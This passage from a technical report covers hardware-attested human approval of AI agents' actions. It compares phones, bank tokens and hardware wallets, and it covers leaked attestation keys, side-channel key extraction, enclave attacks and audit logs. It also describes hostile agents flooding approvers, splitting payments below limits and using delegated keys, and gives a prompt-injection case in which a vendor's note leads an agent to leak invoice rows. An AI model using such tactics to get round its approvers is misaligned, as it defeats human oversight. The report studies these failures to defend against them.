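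The service cannot tell from the signature which screen the reviewer used, because the same key also produces a valid signature on the agent's workstation, whatever the screen there shows. Breckenridge and colleagues count only properties that a verifier can confirm, so they give the key no credit for being used with an intact laptop. A company that manages its laptops and trusts its reviewers may reasonably give the key some credit. An outside auditor would need separate evidence about the laptop, and a reviewer who wanted to delegate could move the key to another machine.

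#### What other vendors and banks say about the missing screen

Some vendors acknowledge this limit. Airlock's *Transaction Approval with FIDO2* describes how its identity software includes payment details in the challenge that a security key signs. According to the documentation, this ties the signature to the payment and protects against phishing, but it doesn't protect against malware in the browser or guarantee that users sign what they see. Airlock recommends accepting only hardware keys with verified attestations, which gives the service better evidence about the key but doesn't make the display more trustworthy.

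German banks consider the limit serious enough to rule out these keys for online banking. The German Banking Industry Committee's *FIDO2* (2025), written on behalf of about 1,700 banks, says that European payment rules require a secure display of transaction data. FIDO2's protocol for communicating with a security key sends the key only a hash, so even a key with a screen would have nothing readable to show. The committee wants the protocol to send the full details, the device to display them, and its response to include a hash of what was shown.

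The Swiss Bankers Association's *Amending FIDO2* (2025) supports the proposal. cnlab's December 2025 overview of Swiss online banking reported that customers still could not confirm transactions with FIDO2. Earlier that year, a contributor to W3C's *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* wrote that transaction confirmation extensions had never been deployed in WebAuthn, apart from a short-lived Android experiment.

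The YubiKey 5.8's signing preview does not change this, because the key still has no screen. Yubico's *Beyond the login* recommends the feature for an agent's high-risk decisions.

A hardware wallet has the same problem if the company uses it only for logins, because a login shows only that the owner was present when the session began. Ledger's *Security Key* explains that agents can use a session the owner has already opened but cannot start a new one. Ledger presents this as a direct way to keep a human in the loop without building an approval system. The same wallet can provide the strong guarantee only if it has an app that displays and signs each decision.

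### Three teams choose a device

The right device depends on who the approvers are, how much they have to read and how capable the attacker might be. The figures below are illustrative and assume that a bank token costs $30, a wallet costs $250, writing and auditing a wallet app costs $100,000, and people lose 5% of devices each year.

| | Small firm | Bank | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| approvers | 6 developers | 50,000 customers | 50 reviewers |
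| device | their own phones | one token each, with a screen | two wallets each |
| hardware cost | none | $1.5 million | $25,000 |
| approval software | adapt existing code | the token maker supplies the firmware | $100,000 |
| expected losses | one phone every three years or so | 2,500 tokens a year, costing $75,000 to replace | five wallets a year, costing $1,250 to replace |
| what the team must trust, besides its own service | the phone's secure hardware, operating system and app, and Google or Apple | the token's hardware and firmware, and its maker | the wallet's secure hardware and operating system, the approval app, and Ledger |

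#### A small firm with phones

The firm should start with the phones its developers already carry. Under these assumptions, wallets would cost $103,000, or about $17,000 per developer, almost all of it for software. Countersign's code is public but only a prototype, so the firm would need someone to adapt and maintain it. The firm would also have to distribute the Android app through Google Play, because Google's verdict shows whether the installed app matches the version there.

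Android phones give the firm better evidence than iPhones. If all six developers are honest and keep their phones updated, iPhones may be good enough, but the firm would be relying on each phone's operating system without evidence that it is intact. The firm should not use iPhones to enforce a rule that a developer might want to evade.

A firm that cannot maintain its own app could use a push-approval app that requires biometrics and allows no fallbacks. An administrator should enroll each phone in person on a computer that no agent has used, so that an agent cannot read the activation code. The firm must still trust the provider about each approval, but this is a large improvement on emailed codes. With six developers, another developer can approve urgent deployments while one replaces a lost phone.

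#### A bank issuing its own tokens

Card readers may be enough for a bank whose main concern is malware on customers' computers. Customers already have the cards, and the weak guarantee holds for anyone who follows the instructions. That guarantee is no longer enough when customers let their own AI agents make payments and then deny responsibility for them. The bank then has a reason to pay for tokens that meet the strong guarantee, such as the Talisman.

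The Paypers' *Wultra launches Talisman personal identity device* reports that the Talisman token has a two-line display and that customers approve payments with a PIN, without typing in the details. Two lines can hold an amount and a payee, but would be cramped for the full description of a software deployment.

The bank should ask Wultra how the payment details reach the token. Breckenridge and colleagues say the service puts the action in the WebAuthn challenge, whereas the German banks say the standard protocol passes only a hash to the device. Wultra may have a sound way around this, but the bank needs to confirm that the signature covers the text on the screen.

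Wultra's sales claims also need checking against a price quote. Roklen24's *Wultra Introduces Talisman, a Personal Identity Device* says that the company has delivered nearly 10,000 tokens to pilot banks and that the Talisman costs a third to a half as much as authenticators without a screen or keypad. For 50,000 customers, each extra dollar per token adds $50,000 to the initial cost.

Lost tokens are a routine expense for the bank, like lost cards. The $75,000 covers only the hardware, and checking 2,500 customers' identities could easily cost more.

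#### A laboratory guarding model deployments

The laboratory has the most reason to avoid phones. The agent asking to deploy a new model may be good at finding flaws in operating systems, and a busy reviewer may be tempted to let the agent approve its own work. Android's protection depends on a large operating system that runs many other apps, while a Ledger wallet depends on much less software and the agent cannot run code on it. Android approvals would also stop if Google's servers were unreachable, because Countersign requests a new verdict for each approval.

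For 50 reviewers, the wallets and app would cost $125,000, or $2,500 per reviewer. The laboratory could use the Ledger Flex, the model the researchers tested Countersign on, and design the app to show reviewers every field of a deployment before they sign.

Ledger's *Security audit* requires an external audit, under a contract with one of the company's partner firms, before an app can be listed in Ledger's own software. The app must also work on all current Ledger models. The laboratory could load a private app instead, but it should still pay for an independent review, since a mistake in that app could affect every approval.

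Each reviewer should enroll a second wallet from the start and store it away from the first. Yubico similarly argues for having a primary and a backup key in OpenAI's account-security programme, which no longer offers manual account resets. If a reviewer then loses a wallet, the laboratory has to buy a $250 replacement and schedule an enrollment appointment, but no deployments are delayed.

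## When the device or its attestation is compromised

A device deserves a strong rating only while it is free of malware, its signing key has never left the chip and the manufacturer has kept its own attestation keys secret. Any of these conditions can fail after the reviewer enrolls. Researchers have extracted keys from certified security chips, and sellers advertise manufacturers' leaked keys online.

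### Four failures and what each one breaks

| Failure | Claims that fail | Approvers affected | Can the service notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| malware on the host | decision and understanding if the device has no trusted display, otherwise none | everyone who reads requests on that host | not from the signature |
| malware on the trusted device | decision and understanding, plus gesture and identity if only the app enforces the fingerprint check | the device's owner | sometimes on Android, rarely on an iPhone |
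| extraction of one device key | all five | the device's owner | perhaps later, from the signature counter |
| theft of a manufacturer's attestation key | all five, for any key enrolled with a forged attestation | potentially everyone whose device relies on that attestation key | usually only after someone discovers the theft |

Attestation of a separate signing device doesn't cover the reviewer's laptop, which malware can infect long after enrollment. If the signing device has a trusted display, the malware can only block or delay build 4f2a, but with a screenless key it can obtain a valid signature for a different deployment. An infected laptop normally affects one reviewer, but a compromised approval website can deceive everyone who uses it, as happened at Bybit.

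Malware on the trusted device can intercept what the reviewer sends to the key for signing. The key stays in the secure hardware, so a signature still shows that it came from a genuine device. If that hardware requires a fingerprint for every signature, the malware has to wait until the reviewer approves something, and can then have a different request signed. If only the app requires the fingerprint, the malware can use the key when nobody is present.

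An attacker who has extracted a reviewer's device key can sign from any computer and set the presence and verification flags at will. Signatures from that key then prove nothing about the reviewer's approvals, though other reviewers' keys are unaffected.

Someone who steals an attestation key can pass off a new software key as one held in genuine hardware, but they can't sign with any reviewer's existing key, and they still have to enroll the new one. Closed enrollment therefore keeps out most outsiders. It does much less against a delegating approver, who already has an invitation. The approver could enroll a software key under their own name and give the agent a copy, and the service would record the key as encumbered.

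### Attestation describes a past state

Breckenridge and colleagues point out that an attestation is a snapshot, and that taking over the phone's operating system later does not invalidate it. Suppose the reviewer enrolls a phone on 1 March and last restarts it on 8 June. Malware takes control of the operating system on 10 June, and the reviewer approves build 4f2a on 12 June. The service's evidence then looks like this:

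| Evidence | What it describes | How long a compromise could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation alone | the phone's boot state when it made the key on 1 March | 103 days |
| Android key attestation with a new Play Integrity verdict | the system that the phone measured when it started on 8 June | 4 days |
| App Attest on an iPhone | the app and its key on 1 March, with no report of a jailbreak | 103 days |

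A Play Integrity verdict that Google issues on 12 June may still miss malware that arrived two days earlier, because Android's verified boot checks for changes to the system only when the phone starts. Requesting a new verdict for every approval therefore shortens the period in which malware can go undetected to the time since the last restart, but does not eliminate it.

Restarting the phone before an important approval would shorten the gap further. It would remove malware that cannot survive a restart, and verified boot should detect malware that has altered the system image. Neither would help if the attacker could use the same flaw to get back in.

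The service could also make reviewers create and enroll a new key every month. On Android, each new key would come with a current record of the boot state, but an iPhone would still provide no evidence about jailbreaking.

A flaw in the phone's secure hardware can make even the original snapshot false. The mobile security company Guardsquare (2026) warns that advanced attackers can manipulate how a trusted execution environment reports the boot state during key attestation, or can leak the phone's private keys. Google's revocation list can mark a key as suspended or revoked, and "software flaw" is one of the possible reasons. Until Google lists the key, the certificate the service receives would look normal.

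### Leaked Android attestation keys

Android phones with factory-installed attestation keys receive them in a package called a *keybox*. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that manufacturers normally encrypt each phone's keybox so only that phone's secure hardware can use it. Their test tools may also accept unencrypted keyboxes. If a manufacturer or supplier lets an unencrypted keybox reach a phone on sale, someone can copy it and use it to attest to keys on other devices. Google's certification rules forbid unencrypted keyboxes in production, but automated tests cannot fully check compliance.

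According to A-SIT Plus, leaked keys are poorly suited to mass fraud because criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and would have to avoid reusing them too often, while phishing is cheaper. The keys are more useful to people who want their own modified phones to pass an attestation check, and to attackers pursuing a particular target. These two groups matter most for approvals, since they include a reviewer who wants to delegate to an agent and an attacker who wants to get one build into production.

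#### How long revocation takes

Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, searching public sites and receiving reports from researchers. It usually takes several days to revoke a key after discovering the leak, and the discovery may come long after the theft. Google usually waits longer if it can first give the affected phones new keys securely, and it also considers how many phones a revocation would affect.

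A-SIT Plus cites community reports that Google often revokes traded keys within days or a couple of weeks after their use becomes visible. Buyers therefore often pay for a key that has stopped working or soon will. A key that one careful attacker uses only once might last much longer.

Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) gives a more worrying estimate. The company claims that it sees misused keyboxes two months earlier on average, and that some in circulation pass both key attestation and Play Integrity. Licel sells access to this intelligence, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If the claim about Play Integrity is right, requesting a new verdict for every approval does not protect against a leaked keybox.

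#### What the newer root certificate makes possible

Google says that leaks affect only factory-installed attestation keys, so phones that receive their keys over the network are not affected. A-SIT Plus suggests that services with high security needs prefer or require such phones.

The root certificate that Google introduced in 2026 gives services a simple way to do this. Phones with factory keys stay on the old root, so a service that accepts only the new root for reviewers' phones should exclude leaked factory keys. Anyone who enrolled before the change would have to enroll again, and reviewers with older phones would need new ones, which is a modest cost for a company with a few dozen reviewers.

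The opposite mistake is to keep trusting only the old root. Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, warns that services which do this now reject most modern Android phones, which blocks approvals from those phones. An administrator under pressure to restore service might switch off the attestation check, which would let the agent enroll a software key without a leaked keybox.

### Extracting the key from a security key

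Security keys have no large operating system to infect, so the main threats are physical. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that someone who has a YubiKey 5 for a few minutes can measure its electromagnetic signals and later use the measurements to recover a private key inside it. This is a *side-channel attack*, which infers a secret from physical traces of a computation.

The flaw was in a cryptographic library from Infineon, which made the YubiKey's secure element. NinjaLab, where Roche works, says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. Certification is still useful evidence, but it does not prove that nobody can extract a key.

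Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. A better oscilloscope added about €30,000, although Roche is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. Recovering the key from the measurements took about 24 hours, and Roche expects more engineering work to reduce this to less than an hour.

Expertise was probably a bigger obstacle than money. The original project took two years. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat it in two weeks. The team captured the relevant signals with a home-made probe but ran out of time before recovering a cryptographic key. They also triggered the security key's touch sensor electronically, which is further evidence that once someone has opened the device, a touch does not prove a person was present.

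#### What owners of affected keys can do

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) covers YubiKey 5 and Security Key devices with firmware before 5.7, YubiKey Bio devices before 5.7.2, and YubiHSM 2 server security modules before 2.4.0. Newer firmware uses Yubico's own library. Users can't update the firmware on a YubiKey, and Yubico offered no replacement programme because it rated the risk as moderate, so a company that wants the fix has to buy new keys.

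Yubico's main advice is to keep hold of the key and deregister it promptly if it is lost or stolen. That is sensible for honest owners, and NinjaLab agrees that using an affected key to log in is still safer than using none. A service can also have the key require a PIN or biometric every time the credential is used. A thief would then need the PIN as well, though malware on the host might already have recorded it.

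None of this stops a delegating approver, who has the device, knows the PIN and can take as long as they like. With the right equipment or a specialist's help, they could copy the key and give it to the agent. For such an approver, the service should no longer treat an affected YubiKey as encumbered.

The flaw also puts attestation keys at risk. Yubico warns that an attacker who recovered one could create a fraudulent YubiKey with a valid attestation. Because a whole batch shares an attestation key, the attacker could recover it from their own YubiKey without needing the reviewer's. If the attestation certificate states the firmware version, the service can guard against this by accepting only version 5.7 or later, since a forger cannot alter a certificate that Yubico has signed. Yubico also suggests asking the YubiKey for a second attestation that uses RSA, a signature method the flaw does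 not affect.

#### Detecting a cloned key

A service can sometimes detect a copied key by checking its signature counter. Ganesan proposes that services revoke an agent's credential if its counter fails to increase, since this suggests that someone has cloned the key. The same rule can apply to a reviewer's key if the device keeps a counter.

Suppose the reviewer's last approval had the count 41. A thief with a copy of the key signs an approval for build 4f2a with the count 42, and the service accepts it. When the reviewer next approves something, the genuine device also sends 42 and the service detects the conflict, but build 4f2a is already in production. Roche adds that in some circumstances an attacker could make the counter useless. The absence of a conflict is therefore not evidence that a key is safe, although a conflict is a good reason to disable the key.

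### Attacks on the server that checks approvals

Some companies may run the service inside an *enclave*, a protected area of a server's processor meant to keep its contents safe even from the server's administrator. This is attractive when the agent or an untrusted cloud provider has administrator rights on the machine. The enclave produces its own attestation to show which software it is running.

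In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that observes traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers used the device to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks reported as fully up to date, and could then produce valid attestations for software running with no protection.

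Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted servers with older memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap also needed less than $1,000 of equipment and produced a usable signing key in under 45 minutes.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic for now, and proposes that organisations endorse enclaves as an additional safeguard.

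A remote agent cannot install a device in a server, but one attack no longer requires that. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker who has this secret can forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including one with every fix installed. Extracting it requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, and enclaves are meant to guard against administrators with that access.

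AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That does not help a service that relies on these reports, which AMD designed to let a verifier tell an updated machine from an outdated one. Shen and Qin showed that the reports can be false on Milan.

| Attack | What it requires | Affected servers | Remedy |
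|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM | physical access and a low-cost device | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; Battering RAM also affects AMD servers with older memory | control physical access |
| TEE.fail | physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5; Nvidia systems that depend on Intel's attestation | verify the server's location, or accept only named processors |
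| Shen and Qin's attack | software control of the host and its firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | use a different processor, because the researchers' main fixes require changes to the chip |

An attacker could use these attacks to run an altered service that appears genuine and releases build 4f2a without asking anyone, or to steal the deployment credentials from the enclave. The attacker still could not forge the reviewer's approval, because the reviewer's private key is not on the server. A production system that checked the reviewer's signature itself would therefore reject the build. A company that uses an enclave should have a second system, outside the agent's control, check each approval before deployment.

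### When 280 approvals are in doubt

Suppose ten reviewers each approve two deployments a day, using phones from the same manufacturing batch. Someone steals the batch's attestation key, and Google revokes it 14 days later. By then the service has accepted 20 × 14 = 280 approvals, all from phones whose attestation is now suspect.

The company could decide to keep them all. *Aegon* (2026) takes this approach in a system where Android devices sign receipts for web content that AI agents read. If Google revokes a device's attestation key, new receipts fail, but those already verified remain valid. This is convenient for receipts but would be dangerous for deployments, because a stolen key is most useful in the days before revocation.

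Rejecting all 280 would also be a mistake. The attestation key certifies a device key at enrollment and does not sign approvals. If the service enrolled a reviewer's device key before the theft, the thief cannot have used the stolen key to forge that enrollment.

In this example, eight of the reviewers enrolled months before the theft, and they account for 8 × 2 × 14 = 224 approvals. The other two enrolled on the day of the theft, just after it happened. Their 56 approvals need further evidence:

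| Approvals | Independent evidence | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 224 from the eight earlier reviewers | enrollment records whose dates an outside system confirms | keeps them |
| 36 from the two new reviewers | the same reviewer's signature over the same decision, made on a hardware wallet | keeps them on the strength of the wallet |
| 12 from the two new reviewers | a recorded meeting in which the reviewer named the build and its target | compares what the reviewer said with what the service deployed |
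| 8 from the two new reviewers, including build 4f2a | none | treats them as unapproved |

The enrollment dates need outside confirmation because someone who controls the service's database could change them. Ganesan's design for recording agents' actions offers one model. Each record contains a hash of the previous record, and other services hold copies of the latest hash, so later changes are detectable.

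The company also needs to know when the theft happened, which is often harder. Google's revocation list has fields for a key's status, the reason, an expiry date and a comment, but none for the date of the theft. If the key might have leaked before the eight reviewers enrolled, their 224 approvals are in doubt again. A security officer who watched each phone produce its key can still rule out an outsider's key, but not the possibility that a reviewer brought a modified phone with a leaked keybox on it.

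Some evidence is too weak to confirm an approval that is in doubt. An office entry record shows that the reviewer was in the building, but not that they approved anything. The reviewer's recollection is useful if they are honest, but a reviewer who let an agent approve builds has a reason to claim those approvals as their own.

The reviewer could also examine build 4f2a now and sign the same description on a replacement device. The new signature might justify leaving the build in production, but it shows only that the reviewer accepts the deployment now, not that they approved it originally.

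#### How the number changes with the failure

If an attacker had extracted one reviewer's device key instead, only that reviewer's 2 × 14 = 28 approvals would be in doubt. An old enrollment date could not show that any of them were genuine, because the attacker would be using a key that the service had enrolled correctly. Each approval would need its own evidence, such as a signature from a second device. The same would be true if malware had controlled the reviewer's phone for 14 days.

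Each day between the theft and the service's rejection of the key puts another 20 approvals in doubt. If misuse goes on for two months before revocation, as Licel's claim suggests it might, the total rises from 280 to about 1,200. It keeps rising after revocation for as long as the service relies on an old copy of the revocation list. Google sets how long a service may keep a copy before fetching a new one.

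A service that checks the list only at enrollment would miss the problem. It needs to keep every reviewer's certificates and compare them with the current list, ideally before each approval. When it finds a match, all ten reviewers in this example lose the use of their phones for approvals at once, including the eight who did nothing wrong. Spares from the same batch would fail too, so the company should keep spares of another kind.

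### How much each defence helps

| Defence | Malware on the host | Malware on the trusted device | Extracted device key | Stolen attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate hardware with a trusted display | prevents false approvals | makes infection less likely if the device runs little software | no help after extraction | no help |
| new integrity checks at each approval | no help | shorten the gap on Android | may stop a thief who has the key but no genuine phone | may fail if the leaked key also passes the check |
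| revocation lists | no help | no help unless the vendor revokes that device | no help unless the company disables the key itself | stop new enrollments once the key is listed |
| two devices from different vendors | help if at least one has a trusted display | the attacker must compromise both | the attacker must extract both keys | the attacker must forge both attestations |

Separate hardware is the best starting point because it deals with the most likely attacker, an agent or malware on the reviewer's computer. A hardware wallet also avoids relying on a phone's operating system, but it still depends on its chip and manufacturer. Roche noted that some cryptocurrency wallets use Infineon chips but had not checked whether the attack works on them.

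Requiring two devices helps against more kinds of failure than any other defence here. The service accepts build 4f2a only if both devices have signed the same digest, so an attacker who controls one device cannot approve the build alone. The benefit depends on the two devices failing independently. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that an attacker compromises each device in a year, and c is the chance of a shared flaw that exposes both, the chance of losing both is roughly

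P = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂.

If two devices each have a 1% chance of compromise and share no flaws, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. A 0.2% chance of a shared flaw raises that to about 0.21%, or 21 times as much. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show that choosing devices with nothing important in common can matter more than choosing slightly stronger ones.

Different brand names do not guarantee this. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports that the Infineon flaw also affected its iShield Key 1 with firmware before 3.35.0. An organization that paired one of these keys with an older YubiKey would have had the same vulnerable library in both. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* says that an earlier flaw in Infineon software affected TPMs in millions of computers, as well as products from several makers of smart cards and security tokens.

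Devices with the same chip do not always share the same flaw, because they can use different cryptographic libraries. NinjaLab says that Feitian's current products with Infineon chips use Feitian's own library and, as far as it knows, are not affected. A buyer should therefore ask each vendor who made the chip, who wrote its cryptographic library and whose root certificate supports the attestation.

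An Android phone and a Ledger wallet make a reasonable pair for high-risk deployments, because they have separate roots of trust and run different software. The company should still confirm that they do not share a chip or library. The second device costs money and takes the reviewer extra time, and losing either one blocks approvals until the reviewer replaces it. A company could require both for production and accept one for the test environment.

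## Checking, keeping and relying on the approval record

Suppose the reviewer approved build 4f2a on 5 December 2026, and an auditor asks about it a year later. By then the reviewer has a new phone and the company has replaced its deployment system. The auditor can repeat the service's original checks only if the company kept everything those checks used.

### What to keep

| What the company keeps | What the auditor does with it |
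|---|---|
| the canonical description of the deployment, with the approval number, nonce and purpose tag | recomputes the challenge |
| the authenticator data, client data and signature | confirms that the device signed that challenge and set both flags |
| the reviewer's public key and the enrollment record | verifies the signature and sees how the company linked the key to the reviewer |
| the attestation, its certificate chain and the enrollment challenge | confirms that the key came from hardware the company accepts |
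| a dated copy of the manufacturer's revocation list | confirms that the list gave no reason to reject the key at the time |
| a timestamp from an outside authority | establishes the latest time at which someone could have created the record |
| the record's position in an append-only log, with a proof | confirms that nobody has changed the record since |
| the deployment system's own log | confirms that the deployed file matches the hash in the description |

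The client data are easy to lose because the 69 signed bytes contain only their hash. Without the original data, the auditor can't show that the hash covers the challenge for build 4f2a.

Kodathala and colleagues store the passkey's response as a receipt, which anyone can check offline with the public key and the site's identifier. The check shows which action the key signed. An auditor also needs the enrollment record and attestation to find out whose key it was and what hardware held it.

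Some certificates may have expired by the time of the audit, so the auditor has to judge them by the date of use. Revocation has to be judged by that date too, and the company needs the dated copy because the current revocation list doesn't show what the service could have known in 2026. The auditor should still check the current list, since a later revocation may cast doubt on the original enrollment.

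The company controls its own clock, so a time in its database is weak evidence. A timestamping authority can provide better evidence by signing a hash of the record together with the current time. The authority never sees the record. Its timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, although the record could be older.

### Append-only logs

An append-only log lets people add entries but makes later changes detectable. Chained hashes like those in Ganesan's design do this, but someone who controls the whole log could recompute every link without detection unless outsiders hold copies. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway protects its chain with a secret key, which stops outsiders, but not whoever runs the gateway, from rewriting it.

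A *Merkle tree* makes it practical for outsiders to check a log. It hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, and a hash function H, the calculation is

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor computes c from the record, combines the three values and compares the result with the published root. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

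The company has to publish the root somewhere it cannot later change. Otherwise it could keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor.

A-Tag, which signs files after detecting a live hand, uses such a log for its keys. According to Gharib and colleagues, the server records key registrations and revocations in Merkle trees and periodically writes a commitment to them on a public ledger. Anyone verifying a tag must ask the server whether the key is still valid, and can check the answer against the ledger.

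This design would leave gaps in an audit of build 4f2a. A-Tag logs keys but not individual tags, so the log would have no entry for the approval. It also provides no trusted timestamps, and it checks whether a key is valid at the time of the check rather than at signing. If the reviewer lost the phone in March 2027 and the company revoked its key, a genuine approval from December 2026 would fail the check. The tag doesn't include the public key, so an auditor without a copy would need the server to still be running.

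A company can close these gaps by logging a hash of every approval record and publishing the log's root each hour. If each signed challenge also includes the latest root, the log can establish the earliest and latest times the reviewer could have signed. Suppose the signature covers the root published at 14:00, and the record appears under the root published at 15:00. Nobody could have known the first root before its final entries existed, so the signature dates from roughly that hour.

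An append-only log cannot make the company record an approval, but the production system can, by refusing any deployment that lacks proof that its approval is in the log.

### What the auditor may write

If every check succeeds, the auditor may write:

> Between 14:00 and 15:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, the key that the company had enrolled for reviewer-12 signed a description of the production deployment of build 4f2a. According to the key's attestation, which was valid at the time, the key was held in genuine hardware. The signed data reported a local user check.

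The sentence names a key rather than a person because a colleague who knew the PIN could have used the device. It also leaves out what the reviewer saw. If the attestation identifies a device or app with a trusted display, the auditor may add that the device showed the request before signing. With an ordinary passkey, the auditor would need separate evidence that the approval page was accurate before adding this.

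The auditor may not write that the reviewer examined build 4f2a and judged it safe. Nothing in the record supports that.

### How often people approve unsafe requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people judge agents' requests. Each of 80 volunteers reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Twenty people used each of four approval screens:

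| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| those details, the user's restriction and a full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| the same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

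Even with the best screen, people approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests. If they had used attested devices, they would have produced 29 valid signatures on actions the user had forbidden.

These rates may not carry over to a workplace. The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media, and they saw far more unsafe requests than a professional reviewer would. With the last screen, people wrongly refused 14% of safe requests. If a workplace reviewer blocked that share of good deployments, colleagues would soon complain, and the reviewer might start approving more requests, safe and unsafe alike.

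A company can measure its reviewers' error rates by occasionally sending them test requests they should refuse, while making sure the service cannot carry them out. It would need a fair number of tests, because if a reviewer approved 5 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true error rate would run from about 11% to 47%.

The record can also include the time between showing a request and receiving the answer. If a reviewer approved a long description in two seconds, they probably didn't read it. A longer delay proves little, since they may have been doing something else.

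### Flooding the approver

A hostile agent can keep sending requests until the approver makes a mistake. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with their simulated approver that sometimes overlooks changes. With no limit on the number of requests, the agent got one approved in every trial. With limits, it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for the default settings runs from 39% to 78%.

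The default limits were:

- one pending request per session, with identical requests merged;
- six calls per minute in each session;
- three pending requests per user across all sessions;
- a lockout after three refusals.

The attack took place within one session, so the cap across sessions made no difference.

The lockout still leaves the agent several chances to get an unsafe request approved. If the approver independently misses 20% of unsafe requests, the chance of approving at least one before the third refusal is 49%. The researchers assumed that miss rate, among others, for a single kind of change. Reducing it to 5% lowers the chance to 14%, so a clearer screen that reduces misses can help even when the number of attempts stays the same.

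Many agent frameworks lack even these limits. Kodathala and colleagues found no cap in any of the seven approval mechanisms where they could measure flooding. In five frameworks, a single model turn could create 20 pending approvals. Microsoft's toolkit, which leaves such limits to the developer, accepted 50.

The company should log refused and expired requests as well as approvals. An approval for build 4f2a looks different if the reviewer had refused nineteen similar requests from the agent in the previous hour.

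Asking less often might reduce fatigue, but it also lets more actions through unchecked. In another simulation, Kodathala and colleagues assumed that each prompt made the next careless approval more likely:

| When the system asked for approval | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| never | 62% |
| for every action | 35% |
| only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The policies' ranking changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so a company would need data on its own reviewers before relying on that ranking.

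### When acceptable steps add up to harm

An agent can also avoid scrutiny by splitting one large action into small ones. If payments under $50 need no approval, it can make twenty payments of $49. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway counters this by adding up recent actions. By default, it requires a new approval once a user's agents pass five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data. In the simulations, this rule stopped every attempt to avoid approval by splitting a payment, all of which succeeded without it.

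An agent could stay just below the limit by moving slightly under $200 every ten minutes, which would add up to nearly $28,800 a day if no other rule stopped it. The company therefore also needs limits on daily and monthly totals.

Totals don't help when the harm comes from how the steps relate. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file breaks the user's restriction.

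Similarly, the reviewer might approve copying customer records to a test server to investigate a fault, and later approve deploying build 4f2a, which was made on that server. If the build contained those customer records, deploying it would publish them. The company would have a valid record of each approval, but neither approval record would show that customer data had leaked.

Hossain and colleagues' *Cumulative Consent Ledger* tries to make these connections visible:

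1. A trusted recorder notes what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's account.
2. Whenever the agent creates a file, the system assumes that the file may contain data from anything the agent used to make it. A file built from invoice rows therefore keeps its link to those rows, even under a new name.
3. Before an important action, the system compares the likely result with the user's original restriction. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown.
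4. The approval screen shows the restriction, the exact action and a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the evidence. It doesn't show the classification, so the reviewer still has to decide.

The last screen in the earlier table led to 29 unsafe approvals out of 120, compared with 39 out of 120 for the full history. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the new layout may not have helped. With either screen, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

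Automatic blocking had a larger effect. Hossain and colleagues ran two small language models on tasks containing malicious instructions, with every request approved unless the system blocked violations and unknown cases:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| forbidden actions carried out, without blocking | 52 of 120 | 58 of 120 |
| forbidden actions carried out, with blocking | 6 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
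| harmless tasks completed, without blocking | 104 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| harmless tasks completed, with blocking | 100 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The system depends on a complete record of events. In a separate test of violations that built up over several steps, it detected 86% of them with complete records but 64% when some records were missing. With incomplete records, blocking unknown cases also cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

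A company could use such a system to block clear violations and send unknown cases to the reviewer. The company should include the consequence statement and the identifiers of the events it is based on in the description that the reviewer's device signs. An auditor could then see whether the company had warned the reviewer about the customer records before they approved build 4f2a.

### What a second approver adds

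A company may require two reviewers for each production deployment. Both then sign the same description, and the service checks that the two keys belong to different people, neither of whom requested the deployment. How much this helps depends on what else is separate:

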